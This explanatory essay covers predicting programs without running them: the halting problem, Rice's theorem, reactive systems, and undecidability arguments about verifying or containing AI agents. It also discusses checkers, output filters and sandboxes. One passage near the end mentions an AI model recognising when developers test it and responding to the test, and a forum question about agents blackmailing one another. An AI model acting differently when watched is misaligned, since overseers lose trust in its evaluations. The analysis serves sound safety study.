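# Predicting what a program will do without running it: reactive programs, exact simulation and the forecasting of AI behaviour

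## What it means to predict a program

In a deterministic program, the code, starting state and inputs together determine every step and output. Two people who run it from the same state on the same inputs will get the same result, but often neither can say what that result will be until one of them has run the program. In the 1930s logicians proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. Other obstacles to prediction rest on unproved conjectures. Prediction matters in practice for programs that keep taking in new input while they run, such as operating systems, flight-control software and AI chatbots.

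In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, an early electronic machine. The program used 1,000 units of storage. When an operator entered a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing wrote that he would "defy anyone to learn from these replies sufficient about the programme" to predict its reply to a number not yet tried.

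There are about 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, so trying them all at two seconds each would take about 600 million years. In a thousand years, the period Turing considered, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs. The example was part of his answer to people who thought that human beings cannot be machines, since nobody has found complete laws for what a person will do. Turing argued that if watching always uncovered such laws where they exist, a thousand years ought to be enough to find those of a simple machine. He had written this machine's laws himself, and he did not believe that anyone would work them out from its replies.

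Turing published neither the program nor a proof that its replies were unpredictable, so his claim was a conjecture, and a clever observer might have cracked that particular program. Cryptographers have since formalised the idea as the pseudorandom function. Unlike the observer, Turing had the instructions and could work out any reply by following them, with pencil and paper if necessary. An observer given the code could do the same, but would still have to carry out the calculation.

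### Fixed in advance and known in advance

Turing explains what a program is by comparing the computer to a clerk who calculates from a rule book and has no authority to depart from it. The computer's rule book is a table of instructions held in its memory. A typical instruction is to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in position 4302. Other instructions send the machine to a different point in the table, sometimes only if a certain position contains zero. These jumps let the machine repeat the same few instructions millions of times, so a short program can specify a very long calculation.

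The machine's state is everything inside it that affects what it does next, namely the contents of the store and the place it has reached in the table. In a deterministic machine, the present state and the next input determine the next state. If the machine has a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the number, it is deterministic only if the throws count as inputs. Turing remarks that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, since a deterministic program can take its "throws" from the decimal digits of π.

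The classic picture of prediction in principle comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every body at one moment, and could analyse it all. This intellect, later called Laplace's demon, would know the future as well as the past. Turing thought that predicting a computer would be easier. Small errors grow in the physical world, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A computer moves between clearly separate states, and a slight drift in a voltage does not change which state it is in, so an engineer can know its state exactly. An error of even one digit in the store still matters, because two states that differ in one digit can lead to wholly different outputs. But the predictor of a program can at least have all the facts the demon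 had, though it must still work out what follows from them.

People tend to overlook the work of deriving consequences from what they know. Turing attributed this to an assumption he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make, that when a fact comes before a mind, all its consequences come with it. He called the assumption useful in many circumstances, but false. One of his puzzles is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question determines the answer, yet most people who understand the question don't know the answer. If they start at 51 and go up one at a time, they will reach it on the thirty-first try, at 81. Until then they are in logical uncertainty, which means being unsure of something already implied by what they know.

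Turing applied the diagnosis to an objection from Ada Lovelace. In an 1842 memoir on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Turing considered a version of this objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He reported that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not calculated enough, or had calculated in a hurry and taken risks. This evidence is a little weak because, as Turing foresaw, a critic can reply that the surprises are no credit to the machine and that a more careful man would have had fewer of them. The diagnosis is a stronger answer, because a person can order every step of a calculation without foreseeing where the steps lead, and Lovelace's sentence is about the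 ordering. Turing also pointed out in a footnote that she did not write that the Engine could do *only* what people know how to order.

At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing returned to Ada Lovelace's view that machines do only what people know how to order. He found it hard to reconcile this view with machines that learn, because someone who trains such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He added that most programs one could put into a computer would make it do things that look senseless or random.

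### Programs that keep receiving inputs

The Manchester program took one number and returned one number. Many programs never finish in this way, and the computer scientists David Harel and Amir Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, singled them out as particularly hard to describe. They called the ordinary kind, which accepts an input, transforms it and produces an output, "transformational". A *reactive* system is "repeatedly prompted by the outside world" and must keep responding. In general, they wrote, it maintains a relationship with its environment rather than computing a function. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) defines a reactive system more mechanically, as a machine that reads its inputs, writes its outputs and updates its state at each step.

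One objection to the contrast, in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* (2016), is that reactive systems also work step by step, and that engineers could not build one unless there were some function for it to implement. This is right for a deterministic program, but the function maps the whole input history, meaning every input the program has received so far, to the next output. Turing had discussed the same point as a paradox about learning machines. He asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe its reactions whatever its history. His answer was that the basic rules never change, and that learning changes something more short-lived in the machine's store.

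Turing also supplied an example small enough to work through. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second, unless someone outside holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. The machine has three states and two possible inputs, and this table describes it completely:

| Position now | Next position if the lever is free | Next position if the lever is held | Lamp |
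|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

If the wheel starts in position 1 and the inputs are free, free, held, free, it goes to 2, goes to 3, stays at 3 and goes to 1, so the lamp ends up off. If the first input is held instead and the other three are the same, the wheel stays at 1, goes to 2, stays at 2 and goes to 3, so the lamp ends up on. Someone who knew the table and the last three inputs, but not the first, could not have said whether the lamp would be lit.

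With k possible inputs at each step, there are k^T possible histories of T steps. Two inputs over four steps give 16 histories. Over fifty steps they give 2^50, or about 10^15, and a computer that checked a billion histories a second would need thirteen days to check them all. Over a hundred steps it would need about 40 trillion years.

A real system's response to one input can depend on many other conditions. In the early 1980s Harel advised the engineers designing the electronics of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. Harel (2009), in *Statecharts in the Making*, recalls asking them what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button. Someone would read out the answer from page 389 of volume A of the specification. Harel would ask whether that still held with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and someone else would point to an exception on page 895 of volume B. By the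 fifth or sixth such question the engineers were unsure and had to call the Air Force, and by the eighth or ninth the Air Force did not know either. Harel realised that the decision might eventually fall to a junior programmer working on a remote part of the code, unaware of its consequences. The aircraft would then have a definite response to that button in those circumstances, but possibly nobody would know what it was. Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990), in *STATEMATE*, wrote that reactive systems "usually display unpredictable, often catastrophic, behavior under unanticipated circumstances". That is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but the Lavi sessions make it plausible.

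A large number of possible histories does not by itself make a program hard to predict. Turing's wheel has about 10^15 histories of fifty steps, but they end in only three states. To predict the final state, it is enough to know the remainder when the number of steps with the lever free is divided by three. Prediction becomes harder when the program has enough states for many histories to end in different ones. Fifty binary digits of storage are enough to give each of the 10^15 histories its own state, and by Turing's figures the whole Manchester machine had about 2^165,000 states.

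### What one may want to know, and what one has to go on

Predicting a program can mean working out its exact output for one particular history, as in Turing's dare. It can also mean working out whether a property holds for all histories. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines a reactive program as having a property only if every one of its possible computations has it. The property may be that some bad thing never happens, or that some good thing eventually does. Predicting a program can also mean estimating the share of histories in which a certain behaviour occurs.

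All of these are easy for the wheel. For any single history that starts in position 1, the lamp is lit after fifty steps exactly when the number of free steps leaves remainder 2 on division by three. In every history, once the lamp goes out, it stays out for at least two readings. This follows from the table, since position 3 leads only to itself or to position 1, and position 1 only to itself or to position 2, where the lamp is also dark. To find how many histories end with the lamp lit, we add up the number of ways to choose n free steps out of fifty, for n = 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 50. The sum is (2^50 − 1)/3, almost exactly a third of all histories. This treats all histories as equally likely, which they need not be, since someone might hold the lever the whole time and the lamp would never light.

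A program that almost never does something may still be able to do it. Suppose an electronic lock opens on only one sequence of fifty binary inputs. A random sequence has about a one in 10^15 chance of opening it. An inspector who tried a billion random sequences would have less than one chance in a million of seeing it open, and could correctly report that it almost never does. But it would be false to say that it never opens, and anyone with the right sequence could prove this in fifty steps.

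The difficulty of prediction also depends on the predictor's access to the program. With black-box access, the predictor can only send inputs and see replies, as in Turing's challenge. Reactive programs are harder to predict this way because each input moves the program to a new state. When the wheel's lamp is dark, an observer cannot tell whether the wheel is in position 1 or position 2. Freeing the lever for a second and checking whether the lamp comes on would settle this, but by then the wheel has moved. The observer may also see only some of the inputs. If two people share a bank account and neither sees the other's transactions, the balance seems to each of them to change without reason, even though the bank's program is following its rules. *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems* traces the apparent indeterminism of reactive systems to this kind of partial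 view.

White-box access means having a program's code or, for a neural network, its weights, the numbers set by training. Someone with this access can in principle work out everything about the program, but still has to do the calculation. White-box access is different from having a copy that one can run. Someone with a runnable copy can return it to its starting state as often as they like and try a different history each time, which an observer of the live program cannot do. Whoever has the code can usually make a copy, but not always one fast enough to be useful. A copy may also be sealed, so that its owner can run it but not read its code or weights.

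### Carrying out the steps or skipping them

Turing observed that anyone with the table of a discrete-state machine can work out what it will do, and that a computer with enough storage and speed can do the same. This is exact simulation, which means finding a program's output by carrying out its steps, or equivalent ones, on the same inputs. A predictor who translates the program into another language, or runs it on a machine twice as fast, is still simulating it exactly, because he still goes through the computation.

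A shortcut gives the same output for substantially less work. Pnueli (2007), in *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems*, gives the example of a program that adds up the odd numbers 1 + 3 + … + (2x − 1). For x = 1,000, the program adds a thousand terms. The sum always equals x², so a single multiplication gives the same result, 1,000,000, and the saving grows with x. What counts as "substantially" less work is partly a matter of convention, but a saving that keeps growing as the computation gets longer clearly qualifies. A process with no shortcut at all is *computationally irreducible*.

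Whether there is a shortcut for predicting the wheel depends on the pattern of its inputs. If nobody touches the lever for a million seconds, the predictor can divide a million by three and get remainder 1, so a wheel that started in position 1 is now in position 2 with its lamp off. This single division replaces simulating a million clicks. But if someone works the lever whenever they like, the predictor has to go through the record second by second and count the free seconds in threes, as the wheel itself does. Both simulation and the shortcut need the input history, and for a reactive program in use, a good part of that history does not exist yet. Some of it will depend on the program's own outputs, as when a pilot looks at the display before choosing which button to press next.

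## Why no method can predict every program

Turing's wheel counts in threes, which gives a shortcut for predicting that wheel only. A general predictor would have to work out the answer for any program and its input. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no such predictor exists, even for the yes-or-no question of whether a program will ever stop, which computer scientists call the halting problem.

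### The halting proof

Every program is a finite text, so one can list all possible programs, shortest first, and number them. Let each program take a number as its input. Suppose a program D can decide whether any program halts. Given two numbers, n and m, D returns an answer after a finite time: "halts" if program n would stop on input m, and "runs forever" if it would not. The proof does not depend on how D works. D might run program n for a while, search for a proof, or use a principle nobody has thought of yet.

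Given D, a programmer can write a short program G, which takes a number n and follows three steps:

1. Run D on the pair (n, n), to find out whether program n halts when its input is its own number.
2. If D returns "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If D returns "runs forever", stop.

G is a program too, so it has a number in the list, say g. When G runs on input g, step 1 uses D to determine whether program g halts on input g, which is this very run. If D returns "halts", G loops forever. If D returns "runs forever", G stops. Both possible answers are wrong, so no program can correctly determine whether every program halts on every input.

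Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, because G's behaviour comes from the diagonal of a table. Here each row is a program and each column an input, and the entries are made up:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **halts** | halts | runs forever | halts |
| Program 2 | runs forever | **runs forever** | halts | runs forever |
| Program 3 | halts | halts | **halts** | runs forever |
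| Program 4 | runs forever | halts | halts | **runs forever** |
| G | runs forever | halts | runs forever | halts |

G differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so G cannot be in the list. But the list contains every program. The proof also shows how to use any halting tester someone has written to construct a particular program on which the tester either returns the wrong answer or never returns one.

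The easy half of the halting problem is confirming that a program halts, which only requires running it until it does. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will. No method can confirm this for every program that runs forever. If one could, a computer could run that method alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually finish. This would determine whether any given program halts, which no method can do.

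The result about halting also applies to other questions about reactive programs, such as flight-control systems, which should not stop. Pérez-Acle imagines a program that runs another program, M, and opens a safe if M ever finishes. The safe stays closed forever exactly when M never halts. An observer who waits long enough will see the safe open if it ever does, but no method can prove that the safe will stay closed in every case where it will.

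The requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer is harder to check, because no method can confirm all the programs that meet it, and none can confirm all those that break it. Consider a program that runs M for n steps when customer n arrives, then answers only if M has not halted. It answers every customer exactly when M never halts, so confirming that it meets the requirement would mean confirming that M runs forever, which no method can do in general. A second program makes every customer wait for an answer until M halts. It breaks the requirement exactly when M never halts, so no method can confirm in general that a program like this breaks it.

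### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that halting is one of many properties that no method can correctly detect in every program. His theorem covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, it covers "returns a prime number for at least one input". It does not cover "has at most 100 states", because that property concerns the program's description, and anyone can check it by counting. The second example comes from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026).

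The proof shows that a method for deciding whether any program has the property could also decide whether any program halts. A program that loops forever on every input lacks the prime-number property, for example, but some other program Q has it. (For a property that the looping program has, the same argument works with the opposite property.) For any program M and input w, we can write a program R that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then does whatever Q would do with R's own input. If M halts on w, R behaves like Q after a delay, so it has the property. If M never halts on w, R never answers, so it lacks the property. Anyone who could tell from R's code whether it has the property would therefore know whether M halts on w. No method can do this for every M and w, so no method can judge every R.

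There is also a direct diagonal proof in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026). It takes any checker that always labels an AI agent either safe or unsafe, and constructs an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own code. If the result is "safe", the agent makes a dangerous request, and if it is "unsafe", the agent makes a harmless one. The checker is therefore wrong about this agent on every input. The construction needs a program that can obtain its own code, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved is always possible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program on an ordinary computer can do this by copying the part of memory that holds it.

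Popular accounts of Rice's theorem easily overstate it. Hendrickson writes in *Rice's Theorem* that one can't "in general" learn anything about a program's outputs just by looking at the program. That is right if "in general" means "by one method that works for all programs", but readers tend to take it to mean "usually". In one online exchange, a writer cited the theorem to argue that, with most algorithms, the only way to be certain of the result is to run them step by step. A reader trained in programming languages objected, using the example of a real mouse called Crumbs and a humane trap.

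Rice's theorem implies that any checker for a property such as walking into the trap will fail on some program, but we can't assume that program is Crumbs. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, which mice don't do. The theorem also concerns behaviour over unlimited time, whereas the trap's owner wants to know about today. A program can easily check whether a simulated mouse enters the trap within its first million steps.

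The writer was right to withdraw the reference to Rice's theorem, but the original thought still holds in another form. Running Crumbs, the simulated mouse, for a million steps is exact simulation, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether there is a quicker way to find out where Crumbs will go.

### What remains possible

For one program and one input, a correct method trivially exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, but it can be hard to know which. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, states that there is no such number, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18. A proof of the conjecture would show that the safe stays closed,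 and the halting theorem does not rule out such a proof. Mathematicians have already determined whether each five-state Turing machine halts when started on a blank tape, in the work that established the fifth Busy Beaver number (the longest run of any such machine that stops).

No fixed set of axioms that proves only true statements about programs can prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If one could, a computer could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through all proofs, because either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. This is a form of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. When one set of axioms can't prove that a program never halts, a stronger set may still be able to.

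Limited memory changes the situation more, because a program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new inputs and is still running after 2^m steps, it has been in the same state twice and will repeat itself forever. Its halting is therefore decidable, meaning that some method can always determine whether it halts. A reactive program with finitely many possible inputs can be checked similarly, by trying every input in every state it can reach. This is impractical for the Manchester machine, which has 2^165,000 states. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is right about every m-bit program must use at least about m bits of memory, and must take on the order of 2^m steps on some short program.

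A time limit has a similar effect. Anyone can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle reuses the diagonal trick to show that no checker can be both always right and much faster. A short program runs the checker on its own code with limit T, opens the safe if the result is "permitted", and does nothing otherwise. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the result, the result is wrong. So a checker that is never wrong must take roughly T steps on this program, which saves little time over running it.

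Pérez-Acle tested this with real checkers and real programs built to defeat them. At every limit tested, every checker that stopped early was wrong about the program built against it. But on 2.2 million random programs, a short test run usually gave the right answer. This shows that the difficult cases are rare among random programs, but it is weaker evidence about useful software, since people don't write programs at random and most random programs probably do little of interest.

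A checker may also answer "don't know". Compilers, which translate code for the machine, similarly reject any code they can't show to be well-formed, including some that would have run correctly. A checker that always answers "don't know" is never wrong, so the question is how much a never-wrong checker has to miss. Pérez-Acle constructs a program, hardly longer than the checker itself, that searches for a certificate of its own safety, valid under the checker's rules, and opens the safe if it finds one. A checker that is never wrong can't issue that certificate, so the search goes on forever and the safe stays closed. The program is therefore safe, but the checker can't clear it.

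An outsider who trusts the checker can see in a few lines of reasoning that this program is safe. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a general version of this contrast. For any never-wrong AI system and any limit T, there is a program with a very short proof that it does not halt within T steps, yet the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. The outsider has an advantage because it is separate from the system, and it does not need to be human, although the paper's title suggests a gap between humans and machines. A second AI system that trusted the first could give the same short proof, but it would fail in the same way on a different program.

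### Undecidability arguments about AI safety

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from these theorems. It defines the harming problem as deciding, for any program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. It then describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and an input, runs the machine on the input, and then executes a routine that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts, so a solution to the harming problem would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct and is essentially Rice's argument.

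To extend this to superintelligence, the authors assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and that its inputs, drawn from the state of the world, can include any input such a machine could take. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it, meaning stop it when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. They add that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable, and that in the best case people would have to accept a small but nonzero error rate.

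An ordinary laptop can also simulate any Turing machine, up to the limits of its memory. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a draft of the same article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues admitted that nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't trigger a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubted that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence that learns and adapts. The theorem applies equally to the phone, so their doubt doesn't follow from it, though it may be reasonable. Even *On Controllability of AI*, in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people will not be able to control advanced AI, describes the proof as working "only for arbitrary programs".

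*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, mainly objects that a theorem about all programs does not rule out predicting particular ones. Similarly, it says, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people could still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that engineers deal with particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check, and that an AI, however capable, could be built not to execute arbitrary subroutines. It accepts that AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice, because they can be complicated enough to have unintended consequences.

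Harm can be undecidable even for one particular program, if that program is reactive and its inputs are unlimited. HaltHarm is a single program, yet no method can tell for every input whether it will do harm. Franco and Gershenson prove the same for a fixed AI agent. They model an agent as a loop that reads everything so far, sends a program to a computer, adds the output to its record and starts again. Their example agent hands its input to a tool, waits for the tool to finish and then makes a dangerous request, so predicting the request requires predicting whether the tool halts.

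How the program is built matters more. Franco and Gershenson designed their agent so that whether it does harm depends on the result of an unrestricted computation. An agent that could run any code but had no means of doing damage would be easy to verify as safe.

CSER's suggestion of avoiding arbitrary subroutines has become harder to follow, since the agents of 2026 routinely write and run code. Franco and Gershenson add that a list of approved tools does not help much if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, because the dangerous program then arrives as data. But real tools usually have time limits, and agents have limited memory. They show that safety becomes decidable under such limits, given a workable test for which requests are dangerous. Deciding it is still PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

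In these agents the undecidability comes from the loop. A language model always finishes computing its next word after a fixed amount of work, but Melo and colleagues note that a model put in a loop with no limit is no longer guaranteed to finish. Bulin (2025), by contrast, argues in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* that a system's undecidability passes down to the parts on which its behaviour depends. The proof is valid, but it applies only to parts whose own behaviour no program could compute, so it doesn't apply to a language model, which is itself a program.

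Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They therefore recommend assembling models from parts with proven properties and making sure that the models halt. If a model takes L bits of input and always halts, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, but a thousand bits would require about 10^301 tests. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter that checks each output before release and substitutes a harmless one if the check fails.

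The filter shows a weakness in the whole containment argument, because one can prevent an output without predicting it. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can run a program in a sealed environment and block the command to open the safe when it comes. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out only by requiring a containment method that never stops a harmless program. The serious difficulty with filters, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is that somebody has to write the test that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and "harms humans" is much harder to recognise than "opens the safe".

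Gumbau Mezquita replies to them that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that hold in all finite structures. So no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide whether any one fixed finite system is safe, though possibly very slowly, and a developer deploying one system needs no more than that.

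He also applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves. He shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it "stays safe after the next modification", and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This conclusion doesn't follow. A system that alternates forever between two harmless programs never stops changing, but a two-line proof shows that it stays safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, but leaves open how many useful ones are built in a way that lets us prove they stay safe.

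*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a more guarded case than its title suggests. Großmann cites several undecidability and complexity results, then notes that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The results count against a general procedure that would certify alignment once and for all. That conclusion is right, but hardly any practical safety proposal depends on such a procedure.

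The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* asks whether reading another agent's source code could ever let an AI agent blackmail it, given that no agent can reliably analyse arbitrary code. But the other agent's code need not be arbitrary. It could be very simple if that agent gained something by being readable.

### Devices that receive the prediction

In all these proofs, the program that the predictor gets wrong contains a copy of the predictor and does the opposite of what that copy returns. Few programs are like this. But a person or machine that is given the prediction can do the opposite without containing the predictor.

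Imagine a box with a lamp and a switch marked "on" and "off". The predictor must set the switch to announce whether the lamp will be lit at noon. Inside, a single component reverses the signal:

| Announcement | Lamp at noon |
|---|---|
| "on" | off |
| "off" | on |
| none | on |

If the predictor leaves the switch alone and writes "on" in a sealed envelope, the prediction comes true, but if the predictor has to announce it with the switch, either announcement will be false. An announced prediction p can be right only if p = f(p), where f(p) is what the device does after receiving p. For this box, f turns "on" into "off" and "off" into "on", so no p satisfies the equation. A bystander who sees the switch and doesn't communicate with the box can still predict the lamp easily.

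Philosophers discussed such cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that even a machine obeying classical physics could not completely predict its own future. A machine that records its own state changes that state by recording it, so its information about itself is never fully up to date. Donald MacKay made a related argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that a person's brain is entirely mechanical, and that an observer has correctly predicted what the person will choose. The observer's calculation assumes that the person does not know of the prediction. If he came to believe it, his brain would be in a different state and the calculation would no longer apply. The observer could allow for the effect of belief, but the new prediction would hold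 only if the person believed it, so he would not be mistaken to disbelieve it.

In both cases secrecy protects the prediction. Michael Scriven tried to remove this protection in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behaviour* (1965). He imagined a person who is determined to frustrate the predictor and has the same data, laws and calculating power. This person can work out the secret prediction and then do something else, so even a silent predictor seems bound to fail.

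In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the gap in Scriven's argument. The predictor and the avoider each have to take account of the other's calculation. Suppose that the predictor needs to calculate for one second longer than the avoider does, and the avoider for one second longer than the predictor. They can't both have enough time. If the avoider finishes, the predictor hasn't, so there is no prediction to frustrate. If the predictor finishes, the avoider runs out of time and acts as predicted. Scriven's argument gives each of them enough time only when they are considered separately. Pérez-Acle's results about time limits have the same structure, because a program can defeat a checker only if it has the resources to run the checker to the end.

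Later writers used the box to separate determinism from predictability. Stefaan Cuypers and Stefan Rummens, in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), accept that a predictor outside a deterministic universe could in principle foresee all of it. A predictor inside it could not, because it may have to interact with what it predicts. Jenann Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), asks what would happen if someone connected Laplace's demon to such a box and forced it to reveal its prediction. Even if the laws fix what the lamp will do, it does not follow that a predictor inside the world can work it out and also give the box a correct prediction.

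The most general version is David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), which covers any physical device that answers questions about the world, whether by calculating, observing or remembering. Every such device has some yes-or-no question it can't answer reliably, such as whether its answer to that same question will be "no". The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) starts from Wolpert's theorem, adds explicit resource limits, and identifies the mechanism as the diagonal step behind the halting problem.

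Some writers have connected unpredictability with free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, rejects unpredictability as a test and asks instead whether a system has goals, alternatives and control over what it does. The box supports his view, since nobody can correctly announce what it will do, yet it plainly makes no choices.

An announcement can also affect what a device does and still come true. A device with two outputs, on and off, can respond to a two-valued prediction in only four ways. If it always stays on or always stays off, exactly one announcement is correct. If it does what is announced, both are correct. Only a device that does the opposite of what is announced makes every announcement wrong.

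A forecaster predicting a quantity can sometimes allow for the forecast's own effect. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) mentions forecasts that set off an "underdog effect", in which news that one candidate is ahead changes who turns out to vote. Suppose that a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by 0.4 points. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate will get 53%. If the pollster publishes p%, her share will be 55 − 0.4(p − 50), which equals p when p is about 53.6, so a forecast of 53.6% will be right.

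Herbert Simon explained in 1954 why there is generally a forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some point. Without continuity, there may be no such point. If voters care only about who is ahead, and give the candidate 45% whenever the forecast puts her above half and 55% otherwise, no published figure comes true. A pollster also has to know how voters respond to forecasts, which is often harder to find out than how they intend to vote. Trivedi and colleagues describe an extreme case, an AI that can foresee everything except how the world will respond to its own deployment.

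The contrary lamp has only one working component and a three-line table, yet any predictor that has to tell the lamp its answer will be wrong. The weather is far more complicated, but it doesn't respond to forecasts, so meteorologists can publish theirs. This kind of unpredictability requires feedback from the prediction to the system being predicted, and complexity alone doesn't produce it. An AI model that recognises when its developers are testing it may have a little of this feedback, because it can respond to the test even if nobody tells it the forecast.

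## When the fastest way to an output is to run the program

Running a program for a million steps reveals what it does in those steps, but the undecidability theorems leave open whether the same result could be found with less computation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that most systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting what they do, and he built much of his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) around the idea.

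Wolfram treats everything that happens, from a running program to a flowing river, as a computation. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. A person or an AI predicting such a process is also computing, and so can't be more sophisticated than the process. Wolfram concludes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that no AI will ever solve all of science, because some questions can only be answered by going through the steps of the computation. He adds that irreducible systems always have "pockets" of reducibility, which are features that can be worked out with little computation, and that science has mostly dealt with these.

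He illustrates this with a neural network of about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples of a simple grid process. Given the first half of new examples, the network continued the simple regions correctly, but in the complicated regions it was only roughly right and lost the details. This illustrates what one network learned from examples, but it is weak evidence about what a cleverer method could do with the rule itself.

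Wolfram's argument is weak where it moves from sophistication to speed. Two computers are equally sophisticated in his sense if each can compute whatever the other can, but this doesn't make every program on them equally fast. The same computer can find the sum of the first thousand odd numbers by adding them one by one or by squaring 1,000. So even if the Principle of Computational Equivalence is true, irreducibility doesn't follow from it. The case for irreducibility has to come from particular processes, and Wolfram's favourites are cellular automata.

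### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All the cells update together, and a cell's new value depends only on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a table of eight entries defines the whole rule, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible tables. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its entries as a binary number:

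| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Suppose the row starts with a single 1. At each step, every 1 sends one copy a place to the left and another a place to the right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. A copy can make k moves to the right and t − k to the left in C(t, k) different orders, where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t. Because copies cancel in pairs, the cell reached by those t moves holds 1 exactly when C(t, k) is odd. By a theorem Ernst Kummer published in 1852, this happens exactly when k and t − k, written in binary, have no 1 in the same place.

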